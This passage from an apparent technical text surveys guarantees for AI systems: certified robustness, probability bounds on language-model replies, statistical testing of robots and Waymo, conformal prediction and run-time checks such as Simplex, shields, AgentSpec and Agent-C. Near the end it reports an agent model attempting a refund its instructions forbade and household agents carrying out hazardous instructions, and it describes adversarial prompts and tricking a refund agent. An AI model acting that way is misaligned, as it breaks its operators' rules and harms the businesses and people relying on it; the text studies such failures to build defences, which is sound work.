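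With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Whether this is large depends on the change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which usually run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, moves the image by

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9

and takes it well outside the certificate. The largest uniform change that the certificate allows is about 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.7, which is also too far. The answer may well stay the same in these cases, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

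The certificate also has a confidence level, because nobody can calculate p exactly. The program estimates a lower limit for p from the noisy copies. If 688 copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.99 at 99.9% confidence, since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001. At this confidence level, the procedure certifies too large a radius for at most about one image in 1,000. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, from 1.16 with 688 copies that all agree to about 1.9 with 100,000.

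A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't hold if the delivery robot saves time by running the original network once per camera frame.

### Stable answers and right answers

Most certificates for image classifiers guarantee that the classification stays the same near a chosen image. In the competition, "near" typically means that each pixel value may change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may, for instance, move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases in that benchmark, but the camera of a robot on a hospital floor presumably shakes far more than that.

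A stable answer can be wrong. A detector that reports "no person" for every image is stable at any radius, but it misses every person. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both right and provably stable. One of the specially trained classifiers from the competition gets 84% of its test images right, and its certified accuracy for changes of 2/255 is 66%. Training the same design for larger changes, of 8/255, lowered the share it gets right to 57%, with a certified accuracy of 35%.

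Certified accuracy relies on the labels that people gave to the test images. New photos have no labels, and they almost certainly lie outside every certified neighbourhood. Suppose an engineer certifies 10,000 photos of a corridor. The next photo shows another person in another position, so thousands of its values differ by more than 2/255 from those of any photo in the collection, and none of the 10,000 proofs covers it. At most, the engineer can treat the 10,000 photos as a sample and use the certified accuracy to estimate how often the network's answers would be correct and stable on new photos of the same kind.

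Certificates for text have the same gap. The sentence classifiers in the table answer safety-critical questions, such as whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers and checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It failed this check in 662 of 1,080 cases, though the numbers that produce a wrong answer may not correspond to any real sentence. In the other 418 cases, the proof covers every rewording in the box, but a customer may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

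### Small controllers and whole ranges

Defenders of these methods can reply that images and sentences are the hardest case. Many controllers take only a few physical quantities as input, and a box that sets a range for each quantity can cover a large part of what the machine will ever encounter. A proof for the whole box applies to any new input inside it, even one that is not near earlier inputs.

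The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. The five inputs are the distance between the two aircraft, the direction of the other aircraft, its heading and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for possible advisories, such as "strong left", and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property might require that the network never advises staying on course if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead. The input set is then a range of distances, angles and speeds, which covers many encounters at once.

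The competition checks ten properties, four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which gives 186 cases. In the original research, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per case. One of them, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 cases.

This is progress, but 47 of the 186 properties turned out to be false. An engineer has to look at each counterexample and decide whether the network or the property needs fixing. A violation doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because the properties concern single advisories, not whole flights. The ACAS Xu properties also cover only part of the possible states, according to the proposal for a benchmark called cersyve.

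Cersyve covers an entire bounded range for control tasks with two to six state variables. A network marks each state as safe or unsafe, and the tool has to prove that no state marked safe breaks the safety rule and that one step of the controller from a state marked safe always leads to another state marked safe. Together these form an invariant, like the one for the refund total, so the system stays safe for as long as it runs. Three tools settled all 12 cases, six of them true and six false.

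These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the result assumes that the formulas for how the system moves are right. In a similar benchmark for a small drone, the drone's motion is modelled by a neural network trained to imitate the physics. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 cases and showed the other 12 to be false, but the proofs apply to the modelled drone, not a real one. A real machine controlled by a neural network can therefore fail even when a proof about the network's output is correct.

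Researchers have tried to extend the approach to cameras by adding a second network that generates images. One benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, joins an image generator to the controller. The only inputs are then the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene, which replaces pixel changes with physically meaningful changes. Several tools solved all 60 cases. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that the real taxiway looks like them.

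### What tools can bound for language models

Language models are much larger than any network in the competition, and they sample their words at random. For a fixed prompt, though, a model assigns a definite probability to every possible reply, so the probability that its reply breaks a rule is also definite. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes upper and lower bounds on this probability. The tool runs the model in the ordinary way, rather than on a range of inputs at once, and tracks how the probability is divided among possible replies.

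A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each run of the model gives the probabilities of every possible next token. BEAVER builds a tree of partial replies and always extends the most likely one. When a reply is complete, a separate checking program decides whether it follows the rule. Replies that the tool hasn't finished could go either way. Therefore

lower bound = probability of complete replies that follow the rule

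upper bound = lower bound + probability of everything unfinished

In an invented example, a model's reply must not contain a private email address. The reply begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "Her" with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. After "Sorry", it ends as a plain refusal 90% of the time. After "Her", it gives a real address and ends 50% of the time.

| Runs of the model | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | Unfinished | Chance of following the rule |
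|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of the reply) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 ("Sorry") | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3 ("Her") | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.54 to 0.85 |

Three runs prove that the model breaks the rule at least 15% of the time on this prompt. The bounds are deterministic, so they have no confidence level, and they hold no matter when the tool stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task, including some with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. BEAVER labelled a prompt "risky" if it was certain that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, and "safe" if it was certain that the model follows the rule at least 90% of the time. For toxicity, Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 prompts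 and safe on 142, while Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 and safe on one. For insecure code, BEAVER left 120 to 161 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

"Safe" is a loose standard here, since it allows one toxic reply in ten. The program that checks the replies can also be wrong. In the toxicity test it is a learned classifier, so the bound applies to the chance that the classifier flags the text, which is not exactly the chance that the text is toxic. Wadhwa and colleagues accept this limit and note that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same checkers.

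The biggest restriction is the length of the reply. Replies in these tests were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks, and each prompt took about two minutes. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most likely reply then has a probability of about 0.03 at 32 tokens and less than one in a billion at 200, so the tool would need an impossible number of runs to account for a meaningful share of the longer replies. The bounds also hold only for the exact prompt and one setting of the model's randomness, and computing them requires access to the model's probabilities. Testing a random sample of prompts can extend the result to the population they came from, but only at some level of confidence, not with certainty.

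Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which far exceeds the length limit. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled chains and bounded only the answer that follows each one. On the coding task, among chains whose draft code was secure, the final answer was still certified as risky after 22% of chains for one of the two models tested and 49% for the other. Someone who approved the answer after reading only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

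*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that proves less, giving only a lower bound on the chance of harm. It searches the same kind of tree but steers towards harmful replies, using a direction in the model's internal numbers that tends to go with harmful text. The bound holds even if the steering is wrong, because the tool adds up the true probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This is useful when harm is so rare that ordinary sampling finds no examples. However, the method can only show that a model is unsafe, because a search that finds nothing gives a lower bound of 0, which is true of every model. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method, and it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did with the same budget.

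Proofs that cover a set of inputs, rather than a single prompt, have only reached much smaller language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates that the next token predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, stays the same under small numerical perturbations. With its safety factor set to 1.5, the method certified 54% of samples at the largest perturbation tested, but at smaller perturbations an attack changed the prediction in two certified cases. With a factor of 2, no attack succeeded, and the method certified 40% of samples at the largest perturbation. The larger factor is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is that attacks failed, so these certificates are weaker than a proof.

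For the refund agent, bounding is probably most promising for the model's payment requests, which are much shorter than its messages. If the shop runs an open-weight model, it could take one recorded conversation and bound the chance that the next action is a payment above 200 dollars without approval. Each new conversation would need a new calculation, whereas the hand-written program blocks such payments in every conversation. The shop would mainly use the bound to estimate how often the program will have to block a payment.

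## Estimating a failure rate from trials

The direct way to estimate how often a whole agent, including its learned parts, fails at its job is to run it many times and count the failures. None of the proofs so far gives this rate. The method works even if a company offers the model only through a programming interface, because the tester needs only the outcomes. The result is a statistical bound. For example, the hospital robot failed on 12 of 400 trips, which supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 5% of trips.

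### From 400 trips to a bound

Before the first trip, the supplier fixes the version and writes down what counts as a failure. Trips by release 3.1 are not trials of release 3.2, so the version has to stay the same throughout. Suppose the robot was also late on four trips because a lift was out of order. The guarantee assumes working lifts, so the supplier may leave these trips out, but only under a rule it wrote in advance. Counting them as failures would raise the bound from 4.8% to 6.0%.

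The trips also have to be sampled from the conditions the agent will operate in. The calculation treats them as independent draws from the same population as future trips, so the supplier might pick them at random from a month's orders in both buildings, including at night. If staff choose trips that they have time to watch, the sample will contain too many trips from quiet hours. The supplier also decides in advance when to stop, for example after 400 trips, whatever the results.

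With k failures in n trips, the upper bound U at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which so few failures would be just barely plausible:

P(at most k failures in n trips, if the failure rate is U) = 0.05

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation. With no failures it reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, or

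n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − U)

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, use the same formula for driverless cars. For a failure rate of at most 1%, it gives 299 trials. For at most one in 10,000, it gives 29,956. A handy approximation is that n trials without failure support a rate of at most 3/n. Each failure makes the test longer:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed for "at most 1%" | Trials needed for "at most 1 in 10,000" |
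|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | about 77,500 |

The robot's 12 failures in 400 trips give a bound of 4.8%, so the supplier's claim is correct, but only just. A thirteenth failure would have raised the bound to 5.1%. The claim also depends on the bound being one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval for the same trips runs from 1.6% to 5.2%, because it allows for errors in both directions. A buyer who reads "95% confidence" should ask whether it refers to a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval.

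A good robot can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 3%, the robot has about a 58% chance of finishing 400 trips with at most 12 failures. With 1,000 trips, the supplier could allow 38 failures, and the same robot would pass about 94% of the time.

The confidence level describes how often the procedure produces a range that contains the true rate. As Kalra and Paddock explain, once the data are collected, the true rate either lies within the stated range or doesn't. A buyer who collects 95% bounds from 100 suppliers should expect about five to be wrong and will have no way of telling which.

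### Steps and tasks

Single steps are easier to test than whole tasks, but multiplying their success rates gives a reliable task success rate only if errors are independent. The earlier result, that 99% per step means about 61% of 50-step tasks succeed, relies on this assumption. Without it, 99% per step is compatible with any task success rate from 50% to 99%. The rate is 50% if no two errors fall in the same task, because each step then ruins a different 1% of tasks, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks.

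The 61% figure is a lower bound only if each step succeeds with probability at least 0.99 *whatever happened before it*. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a similar bound for conversations, which is the lowest probability of a safe reply in any state of the conversation, raised to the power of the number of turns. This bound is valid but soon becomes very pessimistic as the conversation gets longer. The paper gets a tighter bound by grouping similar states and tracking how the safety margin changes from turn to turn. In experiments on six language models, observed safety was above the certified bounds, as it should be if they are valid. This doesn't show that the bounds are useful, because observed safety would also be above a bound of zero.

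Some failures are visible only across several steps. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though each turn is acceptable on its own. Similarly, a tester who graded the refund agent's payments one by one would record three successes for the customer who splits 450 dollars into three refunds.

Testing whole tasks avoids both problems and need not take more steps. If a tester uses single steps to support the claim that at most 5% of 50-step tasks fail, the per-step failure rate must be at most 0.1%, since 50 × 0.1% = 5%. Supporting that rate takes 2,995 steps without an error. Testing whole tasks takes 59 tasks without a failure, or 2,950 steps, and requires no assumption about how errors within a task are related.

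### Asking for help at the right moment

A user can't tell from a failure rate which decisions to trust. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's system, KnowNo, the model generates several possible actions and conformal prediction narrows them down. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one, and asks a person if there are more.

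Suppose someone tells the hospital robot, "Take this to the nurses' station on ward 4", and the ward has two. The supplier has 99 earlier instructions for which it knows the right action. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. The supplier wants 90% coverage, meaning that the set of actions the robot keeps should contain the right one 90% of the time, so it takes the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a score of at most 0.7, or a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the east station 0.5, the west station 0.4 and the pharmacy 0.1, the robot keeps both stations and asks which one is meant.

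The proof uses the rank of the new instruction's score when it is added to the 99 old ones. If all 100 instructions come from the same population in random order, this rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The set contains the right action if the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, which happens exactly when its rank is 90 or lower. The chance is 90/100, and ties can only raise it. For n old cases and a target of 1 − α, the supplier takes the old score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

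This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model also reaches 90%, but it leaves larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

The 90% is an average over all instructions, so some users may get much less. If day staff give 90% of the instructions and get 95% coverage, while night staff give 10% and get only 45%, the average is still 90%. The supplier can calibrate separately for night staff if it has enough of their instructions. A 90% target needs at least nine, and preferably many more. The supplier can't calibrate separately for an individual instruction, because there is only one of each.

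The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 99 cases may be too easy, which makes the threshold too strict. In about 6% of calibrations, the true coverage is below 85%.

Even if the set includes the right action for 90% of instructions, the robot can be right less often than that when it acts alone. Suppose that, out of 100 instructions, it acts alone on 60 and asks about 40. The ten cases in which the set leaves out the right action could all be among the 60, and the robot would then be right in only 50 of them, or 83%.

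More recent work with language models states a confidence level for the calibration itself. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper bound on the risk that a system with a particular configuration produces unsafe text, and the true risk is no higher than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper calculates two bounds from the calibration data and uses the smaller. Both suit risks graded from 0 to 1, but for yes-or-no failures the result is looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 12 failures in 400 cases and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5.3%, compared with 4.8% from Clopper–Pearson.

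### Robots in new buildings

The hospital robot's 400 trips took place in two buildings, so they are weak evidence about how it would perform in a third. For a claim about new buildings, each building is one trial. If the supplier tests the robot in 20 randomly chosen hospitals and it meets the target in all of them, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of such hospitals where it misses the target is 14%. More trips in the same 20 hospitals won't lower this figure.

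A robot's learned policy, the part that turns observations into actions, may already have been trained in the available environments. Its success rate there then overestimates its success rate in new ones. The simplest solution is to keep some environments out of training and use them only for the final test.

PAC-Bayes bounds allow the supplier to train and certify on the same environments. The supplier first chooses a probability distribution P over policies, before looking at these environments. Training then produces another distribution Q, and the robot draws its policy from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n environments,

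true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. A policy that fits the training environments too closely usually needs a large move, which raises the bound. With 1,000 environments, an observed failure rate of 5%, KL = 20 and δ = 0.05, the true rate is at most about 17%. Tighter versions of the formula reduce this to about 12%. If the supplier instead tested the policy on 1,000 fresh environments and saw the same 5%, the ordinary binomial bound would be 6.3%. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when the supplier has too few environments to set any aside for a separate test.

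Simulation can make an estimate from a small number of physical trials more precise. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 60 of 100 physical trials, and a simulator that repeats the same 100 trials gives the same outcome in 90. The supplier also runs 5,000 other simulated trials and corrects their success rate by the average difference between physical and simulated outcomes in the 100 pairs. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 230 physical trials. Without the correction, the simulated success rate could be wrong by any amount. The gain is smaller when failures are rare, because a few disagreements between simulator and reality then account for most of the uncertainty.

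### Language models and the choice of prompts

For a language model, "operating conditions" means a distribution of prompts, which someone has to specify. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing so. The programmer defines a graph whose nodes are concepts or questions and whose edges connect related ones. The program samples random parts of the graph, turns them into independent prompts and passes them to the model. A checker marks each response as desirable or not, and the software computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the results.

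Chaudhary and colleagues take one example from earlier work by Wang and colleagues on conversations designed to extract harmful information. Each node in the graph is a question, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, with one question per turn, and the model fails if any of its replies is harmful. Each conversation counts as one trial, so there is no need to multiply probabilities across turns.

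Chaudhary and colleagues also tested models that interpret images, using driving scenes. They found with high confidence that Qwen-VL gave a safe response at most 10% of the time for right turns in rainy weather. Llava sometimes advised driving ahead despite a barrier close to the car. In a privacy test, they ran BEAVER on a random sample of prompts to extend its bounds from single prompts to the whole distribution. At 95% confidence, the small model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address when the prompts came from an adversarial distribution.

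These are lower bounds on the failure rate, so they show that a model is bad. Bad results are easier to apply to other settings than good ones. If a model leaks addresses on a quarter of the prompts that researchers wrote, it has that weakness whatever real users type. A low failure rate on the same prompts would reassure a company only if its customers wrote similar prompts.

Black-box statistical certification is probably the strongest attainable guarantee for what a large model writes. Chaudhary and colleagues make this claim about real-world deployments, but it is too strong for an agent's actions, because a proof about the hand-written program around the model can rule out an action altogether.

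### Failures too rare to test for

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so testing soon becomes impractical. A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is one per billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without such a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year.

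A Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean record promises on its own. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 299 trials without failure, the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is

∫(1 − p)⁵⁹⁹dp / ∫(1 − p)²⁹⁹dp = 300/600 = 0.5

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The same is true at any scale, so a long clean record gives only even odds of repeating itself. To claim more, the tester needs other evidence, such as a proof about part of the system.

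Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driving. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

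*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial formula. The 8.8-billion-mile figure does use a Gaussian approximation, but for about 96 deaths, which is enough for it to work well. An exact calculation still requires about 435 million miles with one death and 1.56 billion with ten.

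### What Waymo's 271 million miles support

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Its latest figures, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June.

These miles don't establish that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 benchmark, and there has been at least one death. According to *Data*, an Arizona news report on the company's figures, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was killed by another car, which fled. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the bound to 1.75, well above the national rate of about 1.2 in 2024. Waymo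 agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately.

The record is strong for more common harms. The table gives crashes per million miles, with a human benchmark that Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
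| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. Even with so few crashes, the upper end of an exact 95% interval is about 0.03 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The comparison could be biased, and a confidence interval doesn't measure that bias. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. In an independent check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read reports from several companies to make the two sets of crashes comparable. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to tell the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless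 miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate, close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of crashes by human drivers. Slow streets make serious injuries less likely, so they may account for some of the gap. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than an alert, sober driver.

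The record covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas that get little snow. It does not include freeways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites.

Waymo's record also combines many software releases, so it doesn't provide a bound for the current one. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data for each. If a release were used for five million miles, the human benchmark would predict only about one crash with a serious injury, so even a perfect release couldn't be shown to be better. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to approve new releases. The record therefore supports a claim about Waymo's service as a whole, in these cities up to June 2026. To apply it to the next release, a reader has to assume that the review keeps working.

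### How a bound goes wrong

Distribution shift, a difference between the tested cases and those the agent meets in use, can make a correct bound useless. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.5% of simple requests and 10% of disputed ones. If 5% of the test requests are disputes, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. If disputes rise to 20% over a holiday season, the rate rises to 2.4%, although the agent hasn't changed. The shop can detect the shift by recording the kinds of requests it receives, and it can recalculate the rate for the new mix if it tested enough disputes. It can't recalculate the rate for a mix that includes a kind of request it never tested. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its proof holds only if old and new cases come from the same population. One possible sign of a shift is that the robot asks for help more or less often than it did during calibration.

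Stopping when the results look good is harder to notice, because every trial may be genuine. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials but sees one failure, so he continues to 473. After a second failure he continues to 628. Each total, with the failures allowed at that point, would support "at most 1%" if he had chosen it in advance. But an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three points, not 5%, and further extensions raise that chance. An unplanned total such as 473 or 628 is therefore a warning sign. The tester may check the results several times if he schedules the checks in advance and divides the 5% chance of a false pass among them.

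Choosing the best of many versions inflates results even more. If a company gives 20 versions 299 trials each, and every version fails exactly 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through without a failure. The company might then advertise that version as having "at most 1% failures, at 95% confidence". The chosen version typically does worse in its next test. The company can correct for the selection by running a fresh test on the winner alone, or by requiring 597 clean trials from each version, which limits the chance of any false claim to about 5%. *C-SafeGen* includes a theorem for selecting a set of configurations while controlling the chance that any of them exceeds the permitted risk.

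With software agents, another program often decides whether a trial succeeded. If this grader misses 20% of real failures, 299 trials with no reported failures put the bound on the true failure rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. If it misses half, the bound is 2%. Wrongly rejected successes are easier to notice, because a grader that rejects 1% of good results makes even a perfect agent appear to fail. Language models are common graders, and Dantas and colleagues list using them without a reliable record of the right answers as a reason to rate a study at high risk of bias. A tester can check a grader by giving it known failures. If it catches all of 59 typical ones, it probably misses at most 5%. Rereading a random sample of passed trials is less efficient, because few of them will contain a failure.

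None of these corrections helps if an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose the refund agent can be tricked by one message in 10,000. A test with 299 random messages has a 97% chance of missing the problem, and the resulting bound of 1% is true for ordinary customers. But someone who finds the message can make the agent fail every time by sending it repeatedly. Testing with adversarial prompts, as Chaudhary and colleagues do, gives a bound for attacks drawn from their distribution, but an attacker can invent one outside it.

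## Checking the agent's actions while it runs

A run-time check tests an action or a state during operation and can block or replace the action. For example, a customer may use a message that no tester thought of to trick a shop's refund agent into proposing a bad payment. The shop loses money only if the payment goes through, so it can check the payment first. Whoever writes the check has to define which payments are bad but doesn't have to predict the message.

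### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers used this arrangement long before language models. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a machine has two controllers. One performs well but is too complex to verify, such as a neural network that drives a car. The other is simple enough that engineers can prove what it does, such as a controller that brakes in a straight line. A small decision program normally lets the complex controller run the machine and switches to the simple one when necessary.

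The switch has to happen while the machine is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Engineers work out which states are recoverable. At each check, the decision program tests whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the complex controller did in between. If not, it switches to the simple controller immediately. By induction, the machine never leaves the recoverable states. This holds whatever the complex controller does, within the machine's physical limits, much as the proof about the refund program held whatever the language model returned.

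Suppose a driverless car travels at v = 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take hold t = 0.5 seconds after the switch. The car then slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². It needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

On a dry road with μ = 0.7, the car needs 7.5 + 16.4 = 23.9 metres to stop. But if the check runs ten times a second, switching at 23.9 metres may be too late, because the network could accelerate the car between two checks. At 3 m/s², the car would cover another 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 metres per second, and would then need 24.7 metres to stop. The decision program must therefore switch at 26.2 metres.

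The table shows what happens if the program assumes μ = 0.7 everywhere and switches at 26.2 metres, with the car at a steady 54 km/h.

| Road | Actual friction | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 23.9 m | Stops 2.3 m short |
| Wet | 0.4 | 36.2 m | Hits the obstacle at 32 km/h |
| Icy | 0.1 | 122 m | Hits the obstacle at 49 km/h |

The proof is correct, but only for a dry road. Assuming ice everywhere would restore the guarantee, but then the car could drive at 54 km/h only with more than 122 metres clear ahead, which is rare in a city. The supplier could instead limit the guarantee to dry roads, or have the car measure friction and slow down when the road is slippery, in which case the guarantee depends on the measurement. In every case, the guarantee also depends on the car detecting the obstacle in time. If a learned detector misses a pedestrian, the decision program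 receives no signal to switch.

### Shields and barrier functions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so an unprotected robot may have to break a rule to learn that it shouldn't. A shield is software that removes unsafe actions from the robot's options before it chooses, both in training and in use.

Suppose the hospital robot must never run out of power, and each corridor uses one unit. It is five corridors from the charger with six units left. If it goes one corridor further, it will be six corridors away with five units left. It will still have power, but not enough to get back to the charger, so the shield forbids the move.

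To build the shield, software starts with a list of states that break the rule. It adds any state where every available action might lead to a listed one, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The shield then permits only actions that can't lead to a listed state. The guarantee holds however badly the robot has learned, provided the model is right. If the model is wrong, for example because a carpeted corridor uses two units, the robot may still get stranded.

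A list is less suitable for distances and speeds, which vary continuously. For these, engineers use a barrier function h, a number that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They require that h never falls too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Then h is always at least h(0)e^(−αt), which gets smaller but never reaches zero.

For example, let h be a slow robot's distance from a wall, and let α be 0.5 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is four metres away, but at no more than 0.5 when it is one metre away. If its neural network outputs 1.5 metres per second at one metre, a filter replaces this with the closest permitted speed, 0.5. The filter intervenes gradually, whereas Simplex switches controllers outright. This example assumes the robot can change speed instantly. A car needs time to brake,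 so the engineer has to subtract its braking distance from h, and the guarantee again depends on friction.

### Rules tested before each tool call

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do something, such as pay a refund. Many of these actions can't be undone, so the last chance to prevent a mistake is often just before the call.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that are applied while an agent runs. Each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the user has to confirm if the recipient isn't a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or send the problem back to the language model. Unlike the offline checks of workflows, these rules also work for an agent that chooses each step as it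 goes.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. In one, a household agent without the rules carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In another, a driving system using the rules passed all its runs in eight scenarios where it had previously crashed, broken traffic law or got stuck.

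The third agent received 750 risky coding instructions and tried to run code in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Outside two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw, the rules flagged about 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six run because it was harmless.

These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks used in the tests. In a harder test, OpenAI's model o1 wrote rules for the coding and household agents after seeing a tenth of the cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards. o1 wrote the driving rules without seeing any example cases, and they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Newer models may write better rules.

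*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which comes with a proof. Agent-C records each tool call with its inputs and outputs. When the model proposes another call, a logic solver checks whether the record, with the new call added, can still satisfy all the rules. The rules can also refer to the company's data. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

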